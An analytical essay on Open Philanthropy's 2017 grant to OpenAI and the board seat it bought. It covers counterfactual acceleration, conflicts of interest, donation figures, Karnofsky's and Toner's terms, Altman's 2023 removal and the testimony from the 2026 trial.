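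Chinese companies would have joined in too. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI is partly responsible for that small gap, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed everyone, including Chinese companies, what was worth building. But those companies would have had the engineers, the market and access to Google's papers without OpenAI. Governments also now have their own reasons to compete. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

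But the race would likely have started later, with Google further ahead. Microsoft's technology chief estimated that the company was years behind in 2019, and nobody at Facebook was pushing language models as hard as OpenAI was. A lead of a few years does far more for safety than the few months that separate American laboratories today, if the leader is willing to use it.

Google might not have been careful with a lead. It kept LaMDA back when it had little competition, which is some evidence of care, but a large company also has commercial reasons to protect its reputation and existing business. Those reasons would not necessarily have led it to use a lead to work on alignment. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, supported Amodei's call in September, but Google would have had the final say.

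The harm from a race also depends on when it is fastest. Careless work on a chatbot in 2023 could not have caused a catastrophe, but careless work on systems that help to build their successors might. If Meta, Microsoft or a Chinese company would have caught up with Google by the time such systems existed, even without OpenAI, then OpenAI's founding made work less careful mainly in the early years, when mistakes were less dangerous. If Google would still have been well ahead, the founding may have removed the one period in which a laboratory could have stopped to check its work without asking anyone else to stop.

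## The argument for buying influence with a grant

By March 2017 OpenAI was already competing with Google, and Open Philanthropy could not undo that. It could either stay outside or pay for influence within OpenAI, and it chose to pay. It published its reasons because the grant was very large and unusually structured.

The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend the $30 million on whatever it liked. Karnofsky and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit the laboratory about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for intensive study of the policy problems AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research.

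OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on" the partnership. By its own account, then, it did not have enough reason to give OpenAI $30 million without the influence a partnership would bring.

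### From short timelines to a board seat

Open Philanthropy's reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. If transformative AI arrives within about 20 years, the few organisations building it will have far more influence on the outcome than groups that work only on reducing its risks.
2. OpenAI is fairly likely to be one of those few.
3. Nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away, so working closely with such an organisation is worth more than paying for any single line of research.
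4. A board seat and weekly visits would bring Open Philanthropy close enough to affect what OpenAI does.

The claim about the builders' influence has held up well so far. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research now evaluate frontier models, but they depend on the laboratories for access. Governments could overrule the laboratories, but have mostly asked them for voluntary promises.

Open Philanthropy's judgment of OpenAI was also right, though it was not an obvious one in 2017, when the laboratory had no product and far less computing power than Google.

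But OpenAI's importance was also a reason for caution. If AGI came early and OpenAI was one of the laboratories that built it, researchers would have little time to solve alignment, and anything that sped OpenAI up would leave them less. The grant was therefore most likely to do harm in the same situation that made it attractive. Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how much $30 million might speed OpenAI up, and did not discuss this danger in its explanation of the grant.

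Open Philanthropy had some doubts about OpenAI. When the three-year grant ended, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks of AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. The second test would have been unnecessary if Open Philanthropy had been sure that OpenAI would be such a force without its help.

In 2017 it was sensible for Open Philanthropy to value closeness to OpenAI over research. A research project helps only if it applies to the kind of AI that people end up building, and few people then expected this to be a language model. A funder with good contacts at a leading laboratory could change its plans as the technology changed. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn which safety work was worth funding, get to know top researchers, and connect OpenAI with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's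 research centre in Oxford. It also expected the association to raise the standing of safety research.

However, closeness has to last until the important decisions come up. Open Philanthropy was preparing for something that might happen within 20 years, but it committed itself for only three. Its published terms did not guarantee the seat after that.

The premise about the board seat is the weakest. OpenAI's 2017 tax return lists Karnofsky as a director along with Musk, Altman, Brockman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer. With one vote out of about five, Karnofsky would have to persuade the others. Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, which would make them easier to persuade but would also mean he had less to persuade them of. If they did not share its values, a single director could hardly have stopped them. He could make the most difference if they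 cared about safety but had not thought it through, or were too busy to act on it. Open Philanthropy expected roughly this, since it described the two organisations as having shared values and different starting assumptions.

Open Philanthropy could instead have given OpenAI the money for safety work that it asked for. Grants for a specific purpose often change nothing, because the recipient moves the money it would have spent on that purpose elsewhere. But OpenAI spent less than $29 million in total in 2017, and most of its work was on making AI more capable. If Open Philanthropy had reserved $10 million a year for safety, OpenAI would very likely have had to do more safety work. The money would also have done less to speed up OpenAI's other work. But a grant of this kind would not have given Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board.

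### The people who shared a house

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic.

Some of these ties were probably older than OpenAI. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz thanked "Daniela", presumably Daniela Amodei, for getting Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.)

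The ties don't show that anyone acted in bad faith. Open Philanthropy disclosed them voluntarily, and the field was so small in 2017 that a funder who ruled out anyone with personal ties would have had few experts left to ask. It also talked to other AI laboratories and to organisations focused on safety before it decided. But it described no arrangement for keeping the people with these ties out of the decision, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before it was published.

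The advisers' ties to OpenAI do make their good opinion of it weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's leaders were equally likely to be trustworthy or not, and that an outsider would vouch for them 80 per cent of the time if they were trustworthy and 20 per cent if they weren't. If the outsider vouches for them, the chance that they are trustworthy rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Someone who works for them and likes his colleagues might vouch for them 90 per cent of the time if they were trustworthy and 60 per cent if they weren't. His endorsement would raise the chance only to 60 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.75).

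The insiders' knowledge made up for their bias when they judged whether OpenAI was a leading laboratory. They could see the research before it came out, and they were right. Friendship was more likely to mislead them about the character of OpenAI's leaders, and that judgement now looks less sound. Open Philanthropy called the leadership "highly value-aligned" with itself, but within four years Amodei had left to start a competitor, which suggests that he had lost confidence in OpenAI.

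A simpler problem than bias is that Karnofsky could already talk about OpenAI at breakfast with two of its researchers. If the grant was meant to bring him close to the laboratory, he had much of that access for free. The $30 million added a vote, a formal role in overseeing safety, and regular contact with Altman and Brockman. Those are real advantages, but they are only part of the value of having access to OpenAI.

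### What the same funder gave to others

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on alignment for many years before OpenAI existed. OpenAI got eight times as much, also over three years, and critics took the difference as a judgment on MIRI.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000, because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach and found the quality of the work hard to judge. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation then gave it a very positive review of MIRI's research on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the review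 made it much more plausible that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, though its advisers' views still left it sceptical.

MIRI could not have used $30 million. Open Philanthropy meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget with $1.25 million a year, so the whole budget was about $2.5 million a year. One year's payment to OpenAI would have covered MIRI's budget for four years. If Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI down, it would have had to find or train more safety researchers elsewhere, or save the money until there were more of them.

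Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small, though, partly because it feared that a large one "might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". A year later it gave OpenAI 60 times as much, and its published reasoning contains no similar worry about what that would signal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, has since made the broader charge that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it overestimated how far away AGI was, underestimated the danger, and chose whom to fund on that basis. His examples are two reports by people at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's median estimate in 2020 was that AGI was about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone with shorter timelines and a more pessimistic outlook had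 controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. If he is right, MIRI was one of the organisations that lost out, so he is hardly neutral, but he openly asked for evidence against his view.

Some replies gave him evidence about Oxford, which he had also accused. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to draw graphs of when they expected AGI. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Another participant recalled that close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy then expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. This reply is the most relevant, because Ord's colleagues did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants, but it is one person's impression.

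The OpenAI grant is better evidence. Open Philanthropy spent $30 million on the possibility that transformative AI would come within 20 years, which was, by Hoffman's count, more than all its other AI safety grants combined. The two reports that Yudkowsky cites appeared years later, so they cannot have influenced the grant. But Open Philanthropy described arrival within 20 years as "sooner than expected", so it was preparing for short timelines while expecting longer ones. Yudkowsky has said that admitting a modest chance of early AGI does not answer his criticism.

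The grant also does not answer the other half of his charge, about the size of the danger, which matters more here. A funder that thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe can accept that its grant will speed a laboratory up a little in return for some influence, but one that puts the chance at 50 per cent would find that much harder to justify. Nobody has published the figure Karnofsky had in mind in early 2017, so it is hard to say whether he took the risk of acceleration too lightly or just judged it differently.

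### Hoffman's dilemma

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, some people thought it had got a board seat cheaply, because $30 million was equal to only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. Each organisation would make the other look good. On this view, Open Philanthropy got the seat mostly in exchange for the use of its reputation, which people who wanted to reduce AI risk relied on when they decided where to give.

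Readers offered him kinder explanations. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most closely linked the two organisations, suggested that OpenAI might have been glad to give Karnofsky a seat for free, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse others. Or the two organisations might have been planning a safety project that they had to keep secret. The blogger also asked why OpenAI needed an endorsement when it had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted.

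Hoffman replied that he was judging the reasons Open Philanthropy had given. If the real reason was a secret project, Open Philanthropy's explanation was badly misleading, and he found it striking that so many defences of the grant required someone to have misled the public. This is a good answer to the stories about hidden plans, but it does less to support his own explanation, since Open Philanthropy never said that it was selling its approval either.

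Another reader, Kelsey, pointed out a weakness in his arithmetic: OpenAI might not have all the money it had been pledged, so $30 million might be a large part of what it could actually spend. Hoffman thought this plausible, but said it made things worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be "substantially scaling up an organization with a mission of increasing AI risk". In his view, the grant had bought an endorsement if it was small for OpenAI, and had made a dangerous laboratory bigger if it was large.

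A defender can accept the second possibility and still support the grant by arguing that Karnofsky's influence was worth more than the extra growth. Hoffman has not shown that this is false, but his argument rebuts the easier defence that $30 million could not have mattered to an organisation with $1 billion.

### What the money changed

Kelsey was right about the pledges. OpenAI has since described its early years as a time without products or commercial revenue, so it lived almost entirely on donations. The non-profit's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show how much it received (in millions of dollars):

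| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |

Donations over the four years came to $130.5 million, about an eighth of the $1 billion pledged. The grant made up 23 per cent of those donations, nearly eight times the 3 per cent that people had in mind when they called the board seat cheap.

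Open Philanthropy gave almost four-fifths as much as Musk, who donated about $38 million. OpenAI says he gave this before leaving the board in 2018, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports only that he had stopped all payments by 2020. Musk himself wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

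In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about what OpenAI would have done without Open Philanthropy's money, one commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%". He had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019, though the other donors might instead have given more. The same comments appear in the forum's archive under the name of Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. He had better information than almost anyone else in the discussion, but also an obvious interest in the answer.

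Moskovitz is certainly right that the grant did not create OpenAI. The tax returns allow a rough check of his guess about timing. If Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of the three years, OpenAI had received $20 million from it by the end of 2018. OpenAI then had net assets of only about $2 million and was spending about $4.3 million a month, so the grant money had covered nearly five months of spending. Without that money, and without any cuts or new donors, it would have had to turn to investors in the autumn of 2018 instead of March 2019.

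Moskovitz hopes that the grant slowed OpenAI down, and the most plausible way it could have done so is by delaying the for-profit arm. If OpenAI had created the arm earlier, investors would have put in larger sums sooner and pushed for products sooner. But OpenAI created it just after announcing GPT-2 in February 2019. In the autumn of 2018 it would have had less to show investors, and might have got a smaller investment or worse terms. The first effect suggests that the grant slowed OpenAI down and the second that it sped OpenAI up, and the accounts don't show which is larger.

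Another participant in the discussion argued that because nobody can predict which machine learning experiments will work, a laboratory with more money can afford more failures before it needs a success. He imagined an urn from which each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of yielding a result that brings in a major investor. A laboratory with $100 million would have a 63 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with $130 million would have a 73 per cent chance. A laboratory with a billion dollars would be almost certain to succeed with or without the extra $30 million. In this model, the grant's importance depends on how much other money OpenAI could actually get.

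Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had been on the board of Vicarious, the smaller AI company that Open Philanthropy had considered alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, and had seen it go through many rounds of funding. Each round took some modest progress and somebody who liked the story. He added that OpenAI did not need a result worth a billion dollars either, because when its money ran out it would only have had to raise another $30 million. He is persuasive about OpenAI's survival. But a laboratory can survive on modest progress without training GPT-2 and GPT-3 as early as OpenAI did, and the argument about the urn concerns those two models.

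He also said that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its founders' pledge of up to $1 billion. The table makes that doubtful, since most of the money never arrived. The table does support his suggestion that other donors would have given the money if Open Philanthropy hadn't. Donations rose by almost $17 million in 2018, the year Musk left the board, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million was only a fifth of that year's total. The donors who gave the other $40 million might have been willing to give $10 million more.

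The grant is therefore unlikely to have caused a large acceleration. The first $20 million probably let OpenAI do a few more months of research before it took investors' money. The last $10 million, if it came in 2019 as planned, probably changed less because Microsoft invested a hundred times as much that July.

When a critic suggested that OpenAI would not have given up a board seat if it had had better ways of raising money, Moskovitz answered that organizations at such an early stage normally give seats to major backers and lose little by it. He recalled Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you" and "no worries if not". If so, OpenAI wasn't desperate for the money, which makes acceleration less likely. The uncomfortable implication is that it must have wanted Open Philanthropy for some other reason, which is how Hoffman's argument began. Altman may have valued Karnofsky's advice, what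 the association would do for OpenAI's reputation, or both.

The grant may also have affected the struggle between the founders. In his opening statement at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during the talks about OpenAI's future, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Savitt accused him of using his promises of money to bully the others. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year replaced half of what Musk had been giving, and Open Philanthropy did not want to own the laboratory. That must have made it easier for Sutskever and Brockman to refuse Musk control in September 2017, although none of the founders has publicly given the grant as a reason.

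## What the board seat achieved

A director has access if she hears what a company is planning and can comment before it acts. She has influence if the company then acts differently because of her. She has control if she can decide the matter whether or not her colleagues agree. One seat on a non-profit's board should bring access, since directors have a right to information, and may bring influence. It brings control only when the other directors are evenly split.

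Suppose that each of the other directors supports a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the rest. On a board of five, one director's vote is decisive only if the other four split two to two, which has probability 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². On a board of nine, the other eight must split four to four, which has probability 70*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁴. If *p* is 0.5, the vote is decisive 38 per cent of the time on the smaller board and 27 per cent on the larger one. If *p* is 0.8, the figures fall to 15 and 5 per cent, so a lone dissenter among people who mostly agree can rarely stop them.

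OpenAI's board grew while Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, sat on it. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber reconstructed from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website, lists about five members in the spring of 2018, eight a year later and nine by the summer of 2021. This growth made Karnofsky even more dependent on persuasion, which is hard to trace afterwards because board minutes are private and a director who persuades his colleagues has no need to cast a dissenting vote.

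### Karnofsky's term

The best contemporary evidence that OpenAI's leaders took Karnofsky into account dates from September 2017, six months after the grant. The founders were quarrelling over a plan for a for-profit company, and Altman told Shivon Zilis that Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan and might find more money if they dropped it. They did drop it for a while. But the quarrel was mainly about Musk's demand for control, and the evidence is one line in an email about what Altman had told Zilis. That line also suggests that Karnofsky's opinion counted partly because he might bring more money, which OpenAI needed much less from him after Microsoft invested in 2019.

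OpenAI published its Charter on 9 April 2018, about a year after he joined. It is a short statement of principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to succeeding, and to help it finish. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

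Much of the Charter matches Karnofsky's own views. According to its section on technical leadership, for example, OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. This is very close to Open Philanthropy's reason for choosing OpenAI over groups that only work on risk. But the Charter is poor evidence of Karnofsky's influence, because he and OpenAI already agreed on so much. Since January 2016, more than a year before the grant, Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to publish less as AGI came closer, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy saw no clear disagreements left. The public record does not show whether Karnofsky wrote any of the Charter, changed it or merely approved it.

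Karnofsky's part in creating the for-profit arm is just as unclear. OpenAI named him as a director when it announced the arm in March 2019, but nobody has published how he voted. He may have changed his mind since 2017 or lost the argument. He may also have seen no contradiction, because the 2017 plan would have put Musk in charge, while the 2019 design kept the non-profit's board in control of the company. If Karnofsky helped secure that control, it was probably the most important thing he did with the seat. He later disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, held equity in OpenAI, which gave him a personal interest in the company's success.

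The board seat faced a harder test when the people who later founded Anthropic turned against Altman. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. The Times cited three people who knew of the attempt, which it dated to 2021. The scientist was evidently Dario Amodei, who was Karnofsky's brother-in-law.

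What Karnofsky did about the request is unknown. A director can hardly be impartial about a complaint from his own family, so he may have had to stand aside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had listed its "informal relationships" with OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier. In this case they made it harder for Open Philanthropy's representative to act. Removing a chief executive would have been much easier at that time than it was in 2023, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and Microsoft had invested far less.

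Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI made no announcement at the time, and the exact date is not public. The three-year grant had ended in 2020, so he had stayed longer than Open Philanthropy's published terms provided for. Some defenders of the grant think buying the seat was sensible and the mistake was failing to keep it. Open Philanthropy could have reduced the risk of losing the seat by nominating somebody without relatives in the field, although nobody in 2017 could have known that Karnofsky's relatives would start a competitor.

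### Toner and McCauley

OpenAI appointed Helen Toner to its board on 8 September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Between October and November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky from the list of directors on its website and added Toner. Loeber, who described Karnofsky's seat as "bought-and-paid-for", concluded that Karnofsky had picked her to take it.

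Given the dates and her former job, Karnofsky probably recommended Toner, but Loeber was guessing, and he was wrong about the seat. A reader replied that the arrangement had lasted three years and had long expired, so Karnofsky could propose a successor but not impose one. OpenAI's announcement (2021) mentioned Toner's time at Open Philanthropy but neither Karnofsky nor a reserved seat, and it quoted Altman as "delighted" to add her to the board. She succeeded Karnofsky in the sense that she arrived as he left and shared many of his concerns, but she did not represent Open Philanthropy.

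Natasha (Tasha) McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site that covered the trial. Loeber found no account of how OpenAI chose her. She and Toner both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and Loeber thought it improper for two of six directors to have such similar loyalties. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was linked to the funder through Moskovitz. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, as one participant noted in the forum discussion *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*.

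These ties are not enough reason to treat Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as Open Philanthropy's bloc. No one has shown that McCauley or D'Angelo owed their seats to the grant, and D'Angelo had his own AI product that partly competed with OpenAI. At most, the grant was responsible for Toner joining the board.

### The removal of Altman

The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and six by the middle of July. The investor Reid Hoffman left in January, Zilis in March and the politician Will Hurd in July, and the remaining members could not agree on replacements. The departures reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The reader who corrected Loeber about the seat also cited a report that Altman had forced Hoffman out, which, if true, means that Altman helped create the majority that later dismissed him.

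In October Toner and colleagues published a policy paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety and praise Anthropic's. Futurism, relying on the New York Times, reported that Altman met her to complain about it and then tried to get her off the board. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls discussing his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, one or all of whom then asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. He put these into a document for the board.

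On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and, minutes later, removed Brockman as the board's chairman. They had a clear legal right to do so, because the non-profit controlled the company and no investor, including Microsoft, could outvote its directors. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

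The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

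Sutskever changed sides, signing the employees' letter and writing publicly that he regretted taking part in the board's actions. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, five days after the board dismissed him. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What the directors and executives said under oath

The public heard the board's reasons in detail only when Musk's lawsuit came to trial. Lawyers played recorded depositions from Toner, McCauley and Murati to the jury in May 2026, and Sutskever testified in person.

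Toner said the directors were used to not being told things. She testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She had told the same story in 2024, when she said Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. After years of this, she said, all four directors decided that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied that year that it had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why its managers did not think to tell the board, but not why a board responsible for safety should have learned of the release at the same time as the public.

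McCauley testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined, because she thought OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors. She later had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and doubted that the non-profit was really overseeing the company as the stakes for safety rose.

The two executives' complaints carry more weight in one respect, because they worked with Altman every day. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

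Altman denied the charge. Musk's lawyer began the cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he had not been trying to deceive the board and criticised how it had handled his removal.

Four people who held different jobs agreed on the main complaint, which makes it hard to believe that the board invented it. But they had discussed it with one another in 2023, so their accounts are not independent. Musk's side also had a strong incentive to draw out the most damaging parts of their testimony, and the jury did not have to decide who was right.

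The closest thing to a neutral judgement of Altman's dismissal is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board commissioned after his return. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, had not warned important stakeholders, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

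Altman's supporters can say that no safety emergency existed, and the former directors can say that the law let them replace a chief executive without one. The breakdown of trust alone was serious for AI safety, because outside directors depend on management for most of what they know. If Toner was right, the seat no longer reliably gave its holder even access to information.

### Control when staff and money can leave

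The directors controlled a legal entity, but its value lay mostly in people and computers that they could not keep. Employees were free to resign, and Microsoft, which supplied the computing, was ready to hire them. If the board had held out, much of OpenAI's work might have continued inside Microsoft, where no charity's board would have had any say.

Threats of mass resignation are usually empty, because each person who leaves gives up a salary and can't be sure that others will follow. Microsoft's readiness to hire the staff removed much of that risk. Most of them also had a financial interest in the for-profit company that would lose much of its value if their colleagues left. Once a few hundred people had signed, the rest had a strong reason to join them, whatever they thought of Altman.

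This suggests that OpenAI's design had a fault that better directors could not have repaired. The profit caps and voting rules stopped investors from outvoting the board, but nothing stopped staff and investors from leaving together. As OpenAI grew, more money depended on its staff staying, and the board stood to lose more by using its power. In 2018, when OpenAI ran on donations of about $50 million a year, the board could probably have changed the chief executive without much disruption.

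The directors' conduct also contributed to their defeat. They had a document from the chief scientist and support from the chief technology officer, yet they told employees almost nothing. Several employees said at the time that they knew no more than the public, and employees complained about this in their letter. Some observers suspect that lawyers had advised the directors to stay quiet. If the directors had published some of the evidence on the first day, with permission from the people who had supplied it, they might have kept enough staff on their side. They might also have lost anyway, because the financial interests would have been the same. The episode therefore shows that formal control can fail in these conditions, but not whether the failure was inevitable.

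Toner's vote mattered to Altman's removal, but less than the story that the grant bought a board seat implies. If someone loyal to Altman had held her seat, the board would have split three to three and he would presumably have stayed. If the seat had been empty, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have outvoted Altman and Brockman. The case against Altman came largely from inside the company. Sutskever could take it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, whereas a board of employees and investors might not have listened.

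The failed attempt to remove Altman ended whatever value the seat had. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. By 2026 D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who voted for the removal still on the board. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to a model or delay its release, according to Inside Philanthropy.

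In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined both the board and that committee. At the time of the grant, he was Karnofsky's housemate and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. There is little reason to credit the grant with his return almost ten years later. The OpenAI Foundation said the appointment built on the structure it had agreed to in 2025 after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials keep their legal authority over the charity even after a director resigns.

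### Open Philanthropy's own three questions

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would later ask, first, whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. No public document identifies a decision at OpenAI that went differently because of Karnofsky. The best candidates are the delay of the for-profit plan in 2017 and the safeguards of 2019, but the evidence for both is circumstantial. Open Philanthropy came to put much more weight on global catastrophic risks while Karnofsky led it, but it has not traced that change to anything he learned at OpenAI.

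The second question was whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI groups. It clearly did, since it announced GPT-3 just after the three-year term ended.

Open Philanthropy also meant to find out how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of advanced AI. The evidence was already discouraging by 2021. Both OpenAI researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy had left the laboratory, and one had reportedly tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two years later, a former Open Philanthropy employee on the board voted to dismiss Altman because she could not believe him. She and her colleagues on the board complained more about his honesty than about his opinions on risk. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2017 whether OpenAI's leaders shared its values, but it had apparently not planned to check whether they would be honest with their own board.

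Open Philanthropy had intended to review the grant informally every year and in more depth at the end of its term, when it would consider a renewal. In 2022 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum searched for the in-depth review and could not find it, and no published version has turned up since. Open Philanthropy had not promised to publish one. It may have written a review and kept it private, or decided that it needed none because it did not intend to renew the grant. The forum member noticed that OpenAI had received no further grants and took this as a sign that Open Philanthropy was disappointed. The only person who replied suggested instead that OpenAI no longer needed a charity's money because it could by then raise money from investors.

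The silence still matters because of how Open Philanthropy worked. In its farewell to Karnofsky, who left in 2024, Open Philanthropy credited him with "hits-based giving", the policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. A funder that works this way can defend almost any single failure as part of the policy. Outsiders can judge the policy only if they learn which grants succeeded, and in March 2017 the OpenAI grant was the largest AI grant Open Philanthropy had made.

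### What the funders have said since

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, months before the board removed Altman. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and was probably more concerned about the dangers than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He called the claim that OpenAI was a negative force "highly debatable".

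That comparison assumes that some other company would have been doing similar work. This is likely in the long run, but DeepMind was slow to believe in language models, so for a year or two there might have been no such company. The comparison also concerns the founding more than the grant, as Karnofsky recognised. He called the grant "a completely different thing", because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought this had brought benefits but named none. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript, but he seems to have meant that the grant was one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

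Karnofsky described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance for a few years "at a crucial early time". This was a more modest aim than the one Open Philanthropy gave in 2017, which was to be close to OpenAI in case transformative AI arrived within 20 years. The early years would matter most if he helped set rules that lasted. The main rule of that period, the board's control over the company, remained formally in place until the directors first made serious use of it.

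Moskovitz has been more cautious about the grant's benefits. He wrote that it is hard to establish what any one director changes, and that he was not sure what he could legally share. He said in general terms that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was describing access and an attempt at influence, but he did not say what the leaders did differently afterwards.

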